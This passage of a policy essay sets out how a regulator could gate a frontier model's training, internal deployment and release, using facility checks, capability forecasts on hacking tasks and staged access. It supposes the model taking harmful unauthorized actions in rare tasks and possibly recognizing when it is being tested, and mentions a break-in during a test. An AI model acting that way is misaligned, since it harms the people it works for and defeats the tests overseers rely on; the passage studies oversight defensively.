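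Before the run, the regulator can learn more about the developer's facility than about M. It can inspect the network, try to steal a dummy file of weights and check that staff can stop the run. It can also make the permit depend on forecasts of M's abilities. Suppose the developer expects M to complete 20, 30 and 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the run. If M instead completes 21, 29 and then 58 per cent, the developer no longer understands how M's abilities are growing, and the permit could require it to stop training. Salvador likewise recommends estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints to see whether its progress is predictable.

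Of the three gates, only this one could have helped prevent an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. The regulator would still have had to examine the test environment as well as the training run.

When training ends, the developer has M to test. Suppose M takes a harmful unauthorized action in one task out of 20,000. A trial of 2,000 tasks has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem, even if M can't recognize a test. If the 200 employees each give M 50 tasks a day, M completes 10,000 tasks a day, and they can expect one such action every two days on average. Over ten working days, the chance of at least one is more than 99 per cent.

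Internal deployment therefore creates danger but also provides the best evidence about M. The regulator could treat it like an early drug trial, allowing a small group to use M on copies of the company's systems before anyone connects it to the real ones. The regulator would also have to decide whether to let M work on its successor during this period, since mistakes in that work might spread to the next model.

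By the time the developer wants to release M, it has a record of how its employees have used the model in real work. That record may be enough to refuse M, as OpenAI's tests were for GPT-6.1 Astra. It is less useful for approving M, because employees seldom try to build weapons and outside customers will connect tools the developer never tested. Scale also affects what rate of harm is acceptable, because a model that takes one harmful action per 20,000 tasks would take 500 a day at ten million tasks a day.

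If the developer keeps M on its own servers, the regulator can first allow access for a limited number of customers and expand it as evidence comes in. If the developer wants to publish the weights, this is the last approval stage that can work, and the regulator has to consider what people could do with M after removing every safeguard.
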